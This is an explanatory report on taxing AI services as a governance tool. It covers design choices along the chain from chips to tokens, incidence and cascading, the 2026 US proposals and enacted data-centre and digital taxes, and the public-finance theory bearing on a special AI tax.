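# Taxes on AI services as a tool of governance

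## What is a tax on AI services, and what could it be for?

A tax on AI services is a government charge on access to artificial intelligence models, or on the electricity, chips and computing power that companies need to supply that access. The buyer may be a student with a monthly subscription, a software company that pays by the amount of text a model handles, or an office worker whose word processor now includes a model. Until a few years ago, scholars mostly debated an older, related idea, the "robot tax" on automation. Legislatures have since taken up the subject, and proposals have multiplied. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists proposals ranging from a water fee on data centres to a charge on layoffs and a tax on inherited wealth. Much of that list affects AI only indirectly, whereas a tax on AI services applies somewhere in the chain of sales that ends with a customer using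 a model.

### One purchase, from chip to customer

A lawyer might paste a long contract into a review tool and ask which clauses are risky. The company behind the tool probably has no model of its own and buys access to one from a developer such as Anthropic, either directly or through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell it. The model reads the contract and writes its answer in tokens, small units of text that are often a word or part of one. Running the model to produce an answer is called inference, and the earlier process that created the model is called training.

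Developers bill much of this use by the token. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. If the contract is 50,000 tokens long and the answer is 5,000, the tool's maker owes 40 cents for reading and 20 cents for writing, or 60 cents in all. The maker adds its own costs and profit to what it charges the lawyer.

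AI developers rely on data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips that use large amounts of electricity and need water for cooling. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in just under $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had signed purchase commitments and leases of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. The research firm Sacra puts the quarter's revenue at 1.72 times the company's spending on computing and infrastructure, so about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue went on these, though some of that paid for things other than answering customers. At the same rate, a tax on this spending would raise a little over half of what a tax on the company's revenue would.

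A government could step in at any of these points:

| Point in the chain | What the tax counts | Who hands over the money | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Value of the equipment | Importer or data-centre operator | Machines already installed, or installed abroad |
| Electricity | Kilowatt-hours | Data-centre operator | Computing in other places |
| Computing power | Server time, or its price | Cloud company | Firms that use their own data centres, unless the law counts internal use |
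| Tokens | Number of tokens, or their price | Developer or reseller | Training, and models that customers run themselves |
| Revenue | The developer's receipts | Developer | AI that a firm builds for its own use |
| Final sale | Price to the last buyer | Last seller | Business use, by design |

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Faivre and Cen of Carnegie Mellon University, compares three of these points and finds that a tax at each would cover too little or too much. A token tax applies to the use of a model but misses most of the work of making it. A tax on bought computing power also covers training, but it gives large firms a reason to build their own data centres. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic, resells Anthropic's models and runs its own Gemini models. When Gemini runs on Google's machines, there is no sale of computing power to tax. An electricity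 tax covers computing whether it is bought or done in-house, but it also falls on search engines and ordinary web hosting that have little to do with AI.

### Four choices in the design

An excise tax falls on one kind of good, service or activity, such as tobacco or gambling. A general consumption tax, such as a sales tax or the value-added tax (VAT) that most rich countries charge, falls on spending in general. Many governments outside the United States already collect general consumption taxes on digital services, so an AI subscription there often carries some tax even though the tax doesn't target AI. The current debate is mostly about adding excises to these general taxes. A bill from Representative Greg Casar, which Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *Fortune*, would tax major AI companies on tokens or revenue. Senator Ron Wyden, in a white paper on the Senate Finance Committee's website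 (2026), proposes an excise on data centres to help the communities and workers they affect.

The next choice is between a fixed amount per unit and a percentage of the price. Digital Today reports that the investor Mark Cuban has suggested a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. At the full 50 cents, the tax on the lawyer's 55,000 tokens would be 2.75 cents, or 4.6% of the 60-cent bill. A 10% tax would be 6 cents. The previous version of the same model cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, so the same job would have cost 75 cents. The price cut therefore lowers the 10% tax from 7.5 cents to 6 but leaves the per-token tax unchanged. A per-token tax raises the same amount per token when prices fall, but it is a larger share of the price when tokens are cheap. Anthropic charges only 20 cents per million tokens for rereading text that its system has already stored. If a statute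 counted those tokens too, a 50-cent tax would be two and a half times their price.

Economists care a good deal about whether the buyer is a consumer (final use) or a firm that will use the AI to make something else (business use). Suppose the lawyer's firm pays $2 for the contract review, and a 10% tax applies to every sale of AI. The developer's 60-cent sale to the tool's maker is taxed 6 cents. The maker adds the 6 cents to its price, and the tax on $2.06 is another 20.6 cents. The total is 26.6 cents on a $2 service, an effective rate of 13.3%, and part of it is tax on tax. This buildup is called cascading, and a VAT avoids it by crediting businesses for the tax they pay on inputs. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, want token taxes to exempt business use for this reason, so that consumer chatbots would be taxed but AI used in manufacturing or research would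 not. They class taxes on computing power and on robots separately, as taxes on productive capital.

That exemption would remove much of the tax base. According to Sacra, customers who each spent at least $100,000 over a year supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue, and customers of that size are almost certainly organisations. Some of what they buy reaches consumers inside other products, where a tax on final sales could in principle apply to it.

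Finally, a government can tax AI where the seller works or where the customer is. Tax lawyers call taxing by the customer's location the destination principle. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use it in their proposal for a surcharge on inference at the point of sale. The jurisdiction where people use the tokens would collect the surcharge, wherever the developer hosts the model. Customers move less readily than computing does. Anthropic charges 1.1 times its ordinary price for inference that stays inside the United States, which suggests that developers can readily send ordinary requests elsewhere. A tax on data centres in one state or country gives them a reason to do so. The difficulty with taxing by the customer's location is getting foreign sellers to pay.

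### Who ends up paying

The company that sends a tax payment to the government may not bear the whole cost of the tax. Suppose a government puts a 10% tax on a $20 monthly chatbot subscription, treated here as a flat $2 for simplicity. If the seller raises its price to $21, subscribers pay $1 more and the seller keeps $19 after tax, $1 less than before. Pass-through, the share of the tax that the seller adds to its price, is one half. Incidence is how the burden of the tax is divided. In this example, customers bear half, and the seller's shareholders, staff or suppliers bear the other half.

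How many people cancel depends on elasticity, the percentage by which demand changes when the price changes by one percent. With the price up 5%, demand falls by 2.5% if elasticity is 0.5, so a service with a million subscribers loses 25,000 and the tax brings in $1.95 million a month. If elasticity is 2, perhaps because subscribers can easily switch to a free rival, 100,000 leave and the tax brings in $1.8 million a month.

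Elasticity also helps to determine the pass-through, because the side of the market that responds more strongly to price bears less of the tax. For a small tax in a competitive market, the share that buyers bear is roughly the elasticity of supply divided by the sum of the elasticities of supply and demand. Equal elasticities give the even split above, and if buyers respond twice as strongly as sellers, they bear only a third. But only a handful of companies sell the most capable AI models, and sellers with market power may pass on more or less than the formula predicts, so for AI the formula gives only a first guess.

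### Three jobs for one tax

Faivre and Cen distinguish three purposes for a tax on AI services. The first is to correct behaviour. Some costs of AI fall on people outside the transaction, such as residents near a data centre whose electricity bills go up. Economists call such a cost an externality, and a corrective or Pigouvian tax (after the economist Arthur Pigou, who made the argument in 1920) adds it to the price. A developer facing a tax on electricity might train its models to give shorter answers, switch to more efficient methods, or charge customers more. Faivre and Cen count even the higher price as a correction, because it reduces demand. They add that switching helps only if the substitute does less harm overall, rather than moving the same harm outside the tax base.

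A tax can also pay for oversight. Testing models, investigating incidents and auditing companies require skilled staff, and legislatures often pass AI laws without funding them. Tobacco is a precedent, since fees on manufacturers help pay for the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of the industry.

The remaining purpose is redistribution. The revenue can go to identifiable people who have lost out, such as authors whose books were used as training data or households near a data centre. It can also fund retraining, schools and other broad programmes, on the ground that the gains from AI have gone to a few people. In both cases the statute has to earmark the revenue, because otherwise it goes into the general budget and may never reach the people whose losses justified the tax.

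ITEP, a US tax research group, lists acquiring a public stake in AI companies as an aim alongside fairer distribution and pricing harms, and does not list oversight separately. Faivre and Cen's division is more useful for governance because each of their purposes calls for a different tax. A corrective tax should fall as directly as possible on the harmful activity, at a rate near the cost of the harm. A redistributive tax should fall on the gains, through profits or revenue. A tax for oversight needs to raise only what the regulator costs, which may be very little. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked Congress for $73 million for its AI work in fiscal 2027, while one percent of Anthropic's worldwide revenue for a single quarter is about $170 million. A tax that raised only enough for that budget would hardly affect anyone's decision to use a chatbot.

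### Why revenue and deterrence pull apart

The sharpest conflict is between changing behaviour and raising money. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel argue that a tax shrinks its own base if it sharply reduces AI use, and that one that raises real money can do little to slow AI down. In the subscription example, the $2 tax drove away 25,000 of a million subscribers and raised $1.95 million a month. If a $15 tax drove away nine subscribers in ten, it would raise only $1.5 million a month.

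Gordon and Patel find the same problem in specific designs, such as a tax on the computing power used for training, which loses revenue as training becomes more efficient. They regard a tax on windfall profits as the exception because it raises money without discouraging use, but such profits are hard to identify and may be years away.

The conflict between reducing an activity and raising money from it has limits, because Pigou's argument does not require use to collapse. If a request does two cents' worth of harm and the customer still wants it after paying two cents more, the tax has worked as intended and the government has collected two cents. A corrective tax on something people are reluctant to give up can therefore raise a good deal of money for a long time. The two aims conflict when lawmakers promise both a large fall in an activity and a steady income from it, and the conflict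 is most severe when an agency's budget depends on the activity it is trying to reduce.

### Four tests

Whether a tax on AI is useful for governance depends partly on whether it falls on the activity that causes harm. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, in remarks reported by PYMNTS, pointed out that a tax on all computing power would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. A tax may also be the wrong tool for some harms. Faivre and Cen doubt that governments should tax privacy violations or discrimination, because a tax implies that some amount of either is acceptable if paid for.

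Whether the tax raises enough money depends on its purpose, since a national retraining programme needs far more than a regulator does. Exemptions can make the tax easier to avoid. Cuban's plan would exempt open-source models and inference on personal devices to protect innovation, but customers with the necessary skill could use any such exemption to avoid the tax.

The hardest question is whether a tax on AI does better than the alternatives. Gordon and Patel think that stronger taxes on income from capital, where much of AI's profit is likely to end up, would do more for displaced workers and public finances than any levy on AI itself. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, Lockwood and Bray, another expert, both favour taxes on consumption, but Lockwood is open to a token tax while Bray is sceptical of any special excise on AI. For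 other harms, the alternative is a safety rule or a ban, which can forbid activities that a tax would only make more expensive.

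## What taxes on AI use have been proposed, and what is already law?

Congress has not enacted a tax on AI use, and almost every proposal for one dates from 2026. The closest thing to an AI tax in American law is Virginia's charge on electricity used in data centres, which began on 1 July 2026. Chicago and Maryland also tax some AI subscriptions under laws that cover software and computing in general.

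### From robots to tokens

In 2017 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots, arguing that they would displace workers and shrink the tax base. The European Parliament voted down a robot tax the same year. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) recounts Gates's argument and rejects his proposal.

Language models made such a tax easier to imagine, because developers already meter their use to bill for it. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that the government could take 3% of the revenue from model use and redistribute it. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes him calling this a "reasonable solution to the problem", although it was against his economic interest. Gates now wants to tax tokens as well as robots.

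Several proposals followed in the spring of 2026, and The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) covers most of them. In late April Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, called for a 10% surcharge on token charges, roughly the rate employers pay in payroll taxes. Mark Cuban proposed his fixed charge per million tokens in May. Later that month Mallory McMorrow, then running for the Senate in Michigan, published a plan that included a token tax, and on the same day Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an excise tax on data centres' energy use. Others would rather tax computing power, including the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the economist Simon Johnson, who thinks a compute tax is worth considering as a way to slow automation (Cato Institute, 2026).

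On 18 May, Bloomberg Government reported that nobody had formally introduced an AI tax bill in Congress. By the end of September, there were at least four. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* covers Senator Bernie Sanders's bill. Companies would pay that tax once, in shares, so it is not a tax on use.

Other countries have produced fewer and vaguer proposals. Pasquale Tridico, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said in 2024 that Europe should tax AI but admitted that he did not know how. About 170 countries have a VAT, which can already apply to AI subscriptions. A special tax is therefore probably less urgent there than in the United States, which has no VAT.

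### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Base | Rate or method | Who pays | Use of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Revenue from model use | 3% | AI companies | Redistribution, method open | Suggestion, 2025 |
| Schatz | AI companies' revenue | Progressive | AI companies | Retraining and public jobs | Plan, February 2026 |
| Weinberg | Price of tokens | 10% | Companies that use AI | Reserve for displaced workers | Proposal, April 2026 |
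| Cuban | Number of tokens | Under 50 cents per million | Commercial AI providers | Federal debt | Proposal, May 2026 |
| McMorrow | Commercial token use | "Fraction of a cent" per token | Companies that use AI | Apprenticeships | Campaign plan, May 2026 |
| Casar | Token value or AI sales | 2% or 3% to start, whichever yields more | Large AI companies, some users of open-weight models | Public job creation | Bill, August 2026 |
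| Kelly | Computational processing and digital advertising | For processing, a price per 10 kilobytes | Largest technology companies | Worker programmes, unemployment benefits | Bill, September 2026 |
| Warren | Data centres' energy use | Excise on energy | Data centres | Jobs, health care, education | Op-ed, May 2026 |
| Salinas | Data centres' electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Data centres over 1 megawatt | Land, housing, clean-up, infrastructure | Bill, August 2026 |
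| Wyden | Data centres' gross receipts | Low single-digit percentage | Data-centre operators | Displaced workers first | White paper, August 2026; bills by October |

Most of the proposals would spend at least part of the money on workers. Salinas would instead spend it on land, housing and infrastructure. Benzinga's *Mark Cuban Said He Was 'Crucified' For Backing Crypto Regulation* reports that Cuban wants to use it to pay down the federal debt. None of the uses in the table includes testing models or inspecting developers, so the taxes as proposed would do little to pay for oversight.

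Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii has described his tax as a "progressive non-deductible excise tax", in the words of Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). Progressive presumably means that the rate would rise with revenue. Non-deductible means that a company could not subtract the tax from its taxable income. A profitable company paying the 21% federal rate saves $21 in income tax for every $100 of deductible tax, so denying the deduction makes the excise more expensive. For now that would matter less to the leading developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, as Ramzanali points out.

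The bills come almost entirely from Democrats. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) found Republicans generally warier. Senator Mike Rounds said a tax would slow American development and send it abroad, but Senator Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad". Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027, when its two-year term ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

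### Casar's bill

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) is the most detailed proposal to tax AI sales directly. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it with two colleagues on 6 August 2026. It was referred to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026).

A company would work out its tax in two ways and pay the larger amount. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, the first amount is a percentage of the fair market value of the tokens the company processes. The second is a percentage of what it receives for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies. At the starting rates, with V for the value of the tokens and R for the receipts and related transactions, the tax is:

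tax = the larger of 0.02 × V and 0.03 × R

The token amount is larger only when V is more than one and a half times R. Suppose a developer's R is $1 billion, which makes the other amount $30 million. If its tokens are worth $1.2 billion, the token amount is $24 million, so the developer pays $30 million. If it also runs a popular free chatbot and its tokens have a total market value of $2 billion, the token amount is $40 million, and the developer pays that instead.

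Casar gave a different reason for the double test in a *New York Times* interview, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post. He wants to stop companies from "gaming the system" by changing the definition of a token. But the first amount depends on what the tokens are worth, so dividing the same text into fewer tokens should not change it much. The test would be more useful against companies that give AI away or bundle it with something else.

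Whether it would apply to them depends on which tokens count. PRIA refers to tokens processed, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to tokens that companies sell. If only sold tokens count, V will usually be close to R, and the bill is in practice a 3% tax on AI revenue, much like Amodei's.

Both rates depend on U-4, a Bureau of Labor Statistics unemployment rate that includes "discouraged" workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them. The rates stay at 2% and 3% while U-4 is 5% or lower and rise when it is higher. Casar describes the increase as a response to job losses from AI, but U-4 counts people out of work for any reason. An ordinary recession would therefore raise the tax, and layoffs caused by AI would not raise it if other employers were hiring fast enough.

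Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says in Casar's announcement that the tax will raise little revenue if the industry's predictions of mass job loss are wrong. This seems to underestimate the revenue, because Anthropic alone would have owed about $500 million for the third quarter of 2026 at a rate of 3%, if the tax applied to its worldwide sales.

The rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is harder to apply. There may be no developer selling access, so Casar's office says that the company deploying the model would pay, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A bank that replaces half its call centre with a downloaded model would owe tax, but not if it used the model only to offer a new service. Many cases will be less clear. If a firm stops replacing people who leave, for example, the tax authority would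 have to decide why it did so. This test doesn't apply when a bank buys access from a large developer, because the developer owes the tax however the bank uses the model.

PRIA's tax would exclude some research and nonprofit uses and begin a year after enactment, and the Treasury could suspend it in an extraordinary national emergency. All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to create full-time jobs. Up to a fifth of the fund each year could go to existing training programmes.

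In an earlier op-ed in The American Prospect, Casar said that an AI tax should slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme. A tax of 2% or 3% would probably do more to fund the programme than to slow job losses, because a rise of that size in the price of AI is small compared with the cost of an employee.

### Per token or per dollar

Cuban's tax is a fixed amount per token, so unlike a percentage tax, it takes a larger share of the price of cheaper models. The table applies his maximum of 50 cents per million tokens to Anthropic's list prices for Claude Fable 5.2 and to a hypothetical model at a tenth of those prices. The last column shows a 2% tax for comparison.

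| Use | Price per million tokens | 50-cent tax as a share of price | 2% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, text written | $40.00 | 1.25% | 80 cents |
| Fable 5.2, text read | $8.00 | 6.25% | 16 cents |
| Cheap model, text written | $4.00 | 12.5% | 8 cents |
| Cheap model, text read | $0.80 | 62.5% | 1.6 cents |

The lawyer's contract review would cost 6 cents on the cheap model instead of 60, but the per-token tax would still be 2.75 cents, so it would rise from 4.6% of the bill to 46%. A fixed charge of 50 cents per million tokens equals Weinberg's 10% tax only when tokens cost an average of $5 per million, and it equals a 2% tax only when they cost $25. The fixed charge is therefore largest, relative to price, on the cheapest models, which people often use for bulk work such as sorting email.

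David Friedman argues that falling prices would soon make the fixed charge in Cuban's plan ruinous, according to a summary in The AI Daily Brief. He puts the fall at roughly 200-fold a year for two years. That figure probably describes the price of a given level of ability. It can hardly describe the price of the best models, since Anthropic's latest cut was 20% and the same newsletter reports that token prices are now rising. A weaker form of his objection still holds, because a model that matches last year's best at a small fraction of the price would carry the same tax per token.

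Cuban expects his token tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first, according to Shark Tank Blog's *Mark Cuban Wants to Tax Every AI Token*. At 50 cents per million tokens, that would require 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year. *Taxing the Machine*, by the newsletter writer ranbeer, puts the market for access to language models at around 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025, or 18 quadrillion a year, which would have yielded $9 billion at that rate. Cuban's estimate is therefore about the right size if the rate is close to the maximum and customers do not change their habits. At 25 cents, the same revenue would require 40 quadrillion tokens. Cuban's exemption for open-source models might also exclude some of the tokens in ranbeer's total.

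The campaign plans show how easily a per-token rate can be set too high. McMorrow proposed a fraction of a cent per token, and Bloomberg Government reported that Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data processed". If the unit is a token, a tenth of a cent comes to $1,000 per million tokens, which would add $55 to the 60-cent contract review. Even a thousandth of a cent is $10 per million, more than Anthropic charges for reading text. Cuban's maximum is one twenty-thousandth of a cent, or 50 cents per million tokens.

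Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, according to *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026). The tax columnist Andrew Leahey, who finds some of the bill's choices odd, notes that it taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data (Leahey, 2026). Ten kilobytes hold roughly 1,600 words of plain English, while a two-megabyte photograph fills 200 units. A one-line mathematics question fits in one unit but can keep a model working for hours. File size is therefore a poor measure of how much computing a request needs, and an even poorer measure of whether the request replaces anyone's work.

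### Taxes on data centres

H.R. 10102, the Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used in data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Its sponsor, Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon, projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That revenue implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity, the same amount the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated for all US data centres in 2023. The projection therefore probably leaves out growth since then. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock would owe about $8.8 million a year.

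Senator Ron Wyden's more elaborate proposal would tax operators of US data centres. Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* would set the tax at a low single-digit percentage of gross receipts (total revenue before costs). To reach companies that run their own models in their own data centres, it would set a minimum receipts figure for the largest operators. This would include the year's rent, wages and electricity, part of the cost of buildings and equipment, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry. These operators would pay tax on the minimum or their actual receipts, whichever is higher.

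If the costs that count come to $800 million for the year and the margin is 25%, the minimum is $1 billion. A 2% tax on that is $20 million, even if no outside customer paid the company anything. The staff suggest applying the rule to companies with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and to any data centre that devotes more than half its services to a single customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services.

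The tax would exempt internet infrastructure, small in-house IT departments at companies that do not sell computing or AI, and small local operators that do not supply the largest companies. Most operators would also get relief for equipment from before 2024. If a fifth of a data centre's assets predate 2024, its tax would fall by a fifth.

The staff have decided that data centres in space should pay when they serve American customers. They have not decided how to treat data centres in other countries, which is the more pressing problem. Wyden would also end some tax breaks for new US data centres, and Tax Foundation analysts cited by Leddy warn that this could drive investment overseas. By late October Wyden was promoting bills to tax data centres and help displaced workers (Bramwell, 2026, *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*).

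### What governments already collect

Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the Western Hemisphere, has gone furthest. Since July 2026 it has charged data-centre operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, slightly more than Salinas proposes for the whole country. The electric utility generally collects the tax, according to Wingfield (2026) in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*. Operators that generate their own power must report and pay the tax themselves, so they cannot avoid it by building a private power plant. The tax runs until 30 June 2028.

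Virginia's tax on data centre electricity does not single out AI. A data centre that stores bank records pays the same rate as one full of AI chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* notes that the tax exempts facilities whose main function is to provide internet access or communication services.

Virginia also caps the revenue at $600 million a year. If collections exceed the cap, each operator gets back its share of the excess, according to BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*. The cap corresponds to about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or an average draw of 6.2 gigawatts. If data centres used 70 billion kilowatt-hours, they would pay $770 million and get $170 million back, for an effective rate of about 0.86 cents per kilowatt-hour. Beyond the cap, the effective rate falls as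 the industry uses more electricity, whereas a tax meant to restrain demand would raise it.

Virginia meanwhile kept a much larger subsidy, which exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on equipment and software. Wingfield reports that they made $33.2 billion of exempt purchases in fiscal 2025. At 5%, a little below Virginia's general rate, the tax on those purchases would have been $1.66 billion, nearly three times the most that the electricity tax can raise. The state's actual loss is smaller, since some of the data centres might have gone elsewhere without the exemption. The legislature's audit commission estimated that each dollar of forgone tax brought in about 48 cents of other state revenue. Lawmakers considered ending the exemption in 2026 and chose the electricity tax instead. A legislative subcommittee is due to recommend next steps by 15 December 2026.

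Elsewhere, ordinary sales taxes fall on customers. Ramzanali lists taxes on cloud computing and digital goods as ways to tax AI, and some governments adopted these before anyone had proposed a token tax. Chicago's personal property lease transaction tax, originally a tax on renting things such as equipment, also covers customers who pay to use software that runs on the provider's computers. The tax seems to cover paid chatbots. The city raised the rate from 9% to 11% in January 2025 and to 15% in January 2026, so the tax on a $20 monthly subscription would be $3.

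Maryland has taxed data-processing, information-technology and software-publishing services at 3% since July 2025. That rate is aimed mainly at business purchases, while consumer software subscriptions generally fall under the state's 6% tax on digital products. A Maryland firm that buys access to a model may therefore already pay 3%, which is also the proposed starting rate on AI revenue in Casar's bill, and a Chicago firm may pay 15%.

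## Does public-finance theory support a special tax on AI?

Standard theory mostly counts against a special tax on AI. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that governments should not tax what firms buy in order to produce, so a token tax on firms conflicts with their result. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed that governments should tax most of what households buy at the same rate, so a surcharge on consumer chatbots conflicts with theirs. Both results rest on assumptions, and most serious arguments for taxing AI depend on at least one of those assumptions being false.

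### What firms buy from one another

Nearly all taxes change what people do, since taxes on wages discourage work and taxes on goods discourage buying. Diamond and Mirrlees proved in 1971 that even a government that must rely on such taxes should not tax the goods and services that firms sell to one another. Economists call this principle production efficiency. Suppose an insurer can process a claim with $4 of AI or $5 of older software. A 30% tax on AI raises its cost to $5.20, so the insurer goes back to the older software. Each claim then uses an extra dollar of resources, and the tax raises nothing. A tax on insurance policies would raise money without giving the insurer a reason to choose the more expensive method.

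As Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) explain in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, the theorem holds only if the government has enough separate taxes to influence every relative price in the economy. If AI cut the pay of paralegals but not of plumbers, for example, the government would have to be able to tax the two at different rates even when they earned the same. Real income taxes don't vary by occupation in this way. The proof also assumes competitive markets, no external harms and no pure profits that escape tax. The market for the most capable models has only a handful of sellers, so it fits those conditions poorly.

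A tax on firms' purchases does more damage if it cascades, as in the contract-review example. Suppose a developer sells model access to a software company. The software company builds a financial-planning tool and sells it to an advice firm, which uses it to serve households. Each of the three adds $100 of its own costs and profit and passes on any tax in full. The table compares a 5% excise on every sale of AI with a 5% VAT.

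| Seller | Price before excise | Excise | Price before VAT | VAT charged | Credit for VAT on inputs | VAT handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100.00 | $5.00 | $100 | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| Software company | $205.00 | $10.25 | $200 | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Advice firm | $315.25 | $15.76 | $300 | $15 | $10 | $5 |
| Total tax | | $31.01 | | | | $15 |

The household pays $331.01 under the excise and $315 under the VAT. Although the excise has a nominal rate of 5%, it adds 10.3% to the $300 of work that went into the service. If the three firms merged, they would make only one taxable sale, and the excise would fall to $15. The excise therefore favours companies that build the model, the tool and the final product themselves, whatever the merits of doing so.

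In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht warns that a tax on computing would compound in the same way, and compares it to a 10% tariff on car parts that becomes a 30% tax on the finished car. That can happen only if the tax applies at several stages. A 10% tax applied once, to computing power, would add at most about 10% to the price of a finished product, and far less where computing is a small part of the cost. Lawmakers can avoid cascading by taxing a single stage or crediting the tax already paid. These designs would not solve the insurer's problem, because even a single-stage tax gives firms a reason to choose a more expensive method.

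### What households buy

Atkinson and Stiglitz's 1976 theorem is about taxing some consumer goods more than others. Suppose a government wants the rich to pay more, and puts a high tax on premium AI subscriptions because high earners buy most of them. Like an income tax, this tax weakens the incentive to earn a high income, but it also pushes people away from a product they would otherwise have chosen. An income tax that took the same money from the same people would not distort their choice of products.

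The theorem assumes that the government has a flexible income tax, that people have the same tastes, and that their choice among goods does not depend on how much they work. Economists call this last condition weak separability. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, report that most economists consider it a poor approximation for certain goods but a reasonable one for most. The theorem also takes the relative wages of different kinds of workers as given, an assumption that matters a good deal for AI.

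The exceptions mostly involve time. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of a dishwasher. Governments can tax the machine but not the time people spend washing dishes by hand, so a uniform tax leads some people to wash by hand instead. A somewhat higher tax on goods that take up a lot of time can offset this. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that fills in a tax return in a minute should probably bear less tax than average, and one that people chat with all evening should bear more. This supports different rates for different AI services, but not a single special rate on all of them.

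### If AI takes over most work

Korinek and Lockwood ask what happens to these principles if machines can eventually do almost all valuable work. They divide the change into two stages. In the first, labour earns a shrinking share of income, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, autonomous AI systems also use up a growing share of output for their own purposes, or their few owners reinvest nearly all of it.

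The trouble in the first stage is that governments depend on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood use a standard model in which capital earns a share α of output and labour earns the rest, 1 − α. A tax on wages at rate τ therefore raises τ(1 − α) of output. But a higher rate also makes people work less, by an amount that depends on the elasticity of labour supply, ε. Raising the rate brings in more money until it reaches 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)), and beyond that point revenue falls. The most that labour taxes can raise is then:

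maximum labour-tax revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

The table works this out for an elasticity of 0.5. Its last column shows what an ordinary 30% tax on wages would bring in.

| Capital share α | Revenue-maximising rate | Maximum revenue, share of output | Revenue at 30%, share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 15% |
| 70% | 87% | 26% | 9% |
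| 90% | 95% | 9.5% | 3% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1% | 0.3% |

All US taxes together come to about 25% of GDP. On these assumptions, the maximum that labour taxes could raise stays above that level until capital's share passes 71%, but raising the maximum would mean taxing wages at 87%, which no government is likely to do. With wages taxed at a constant 30%, a rise in capital's share from a third to a half would already reduce revenue by 5% of output, or about a fifth of what the United States now collects. Output would probably be much larger by then, so revenue in dollars could still go up.

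Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing consumption, because people who live on dividends still spend them. They show that a constant consumption tax at rate τ is equivalent to a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on wages and on the wealth people already hold. A 25% consumption tax works like a 20% tax on both. A constant rate does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend their money now or later. Replacing all current US taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%.

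Korinek and Lockwood therefore accept token taxes early and compute taxes only later. They class a token tax on final use as a consumption tax, which a government could collect through an ordinary VAT or sales tax. A compute tax falls on capital. In the first stage it would discourage people from building the data centres that make the economy more productive, so Korinek and Lockwood would use it then only if consumption taxes ran into limits such as evasion. In the second stage human spending is too small a tax base, so taxing capital directly becomes the main way for people to get a share of what AI produces. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%.

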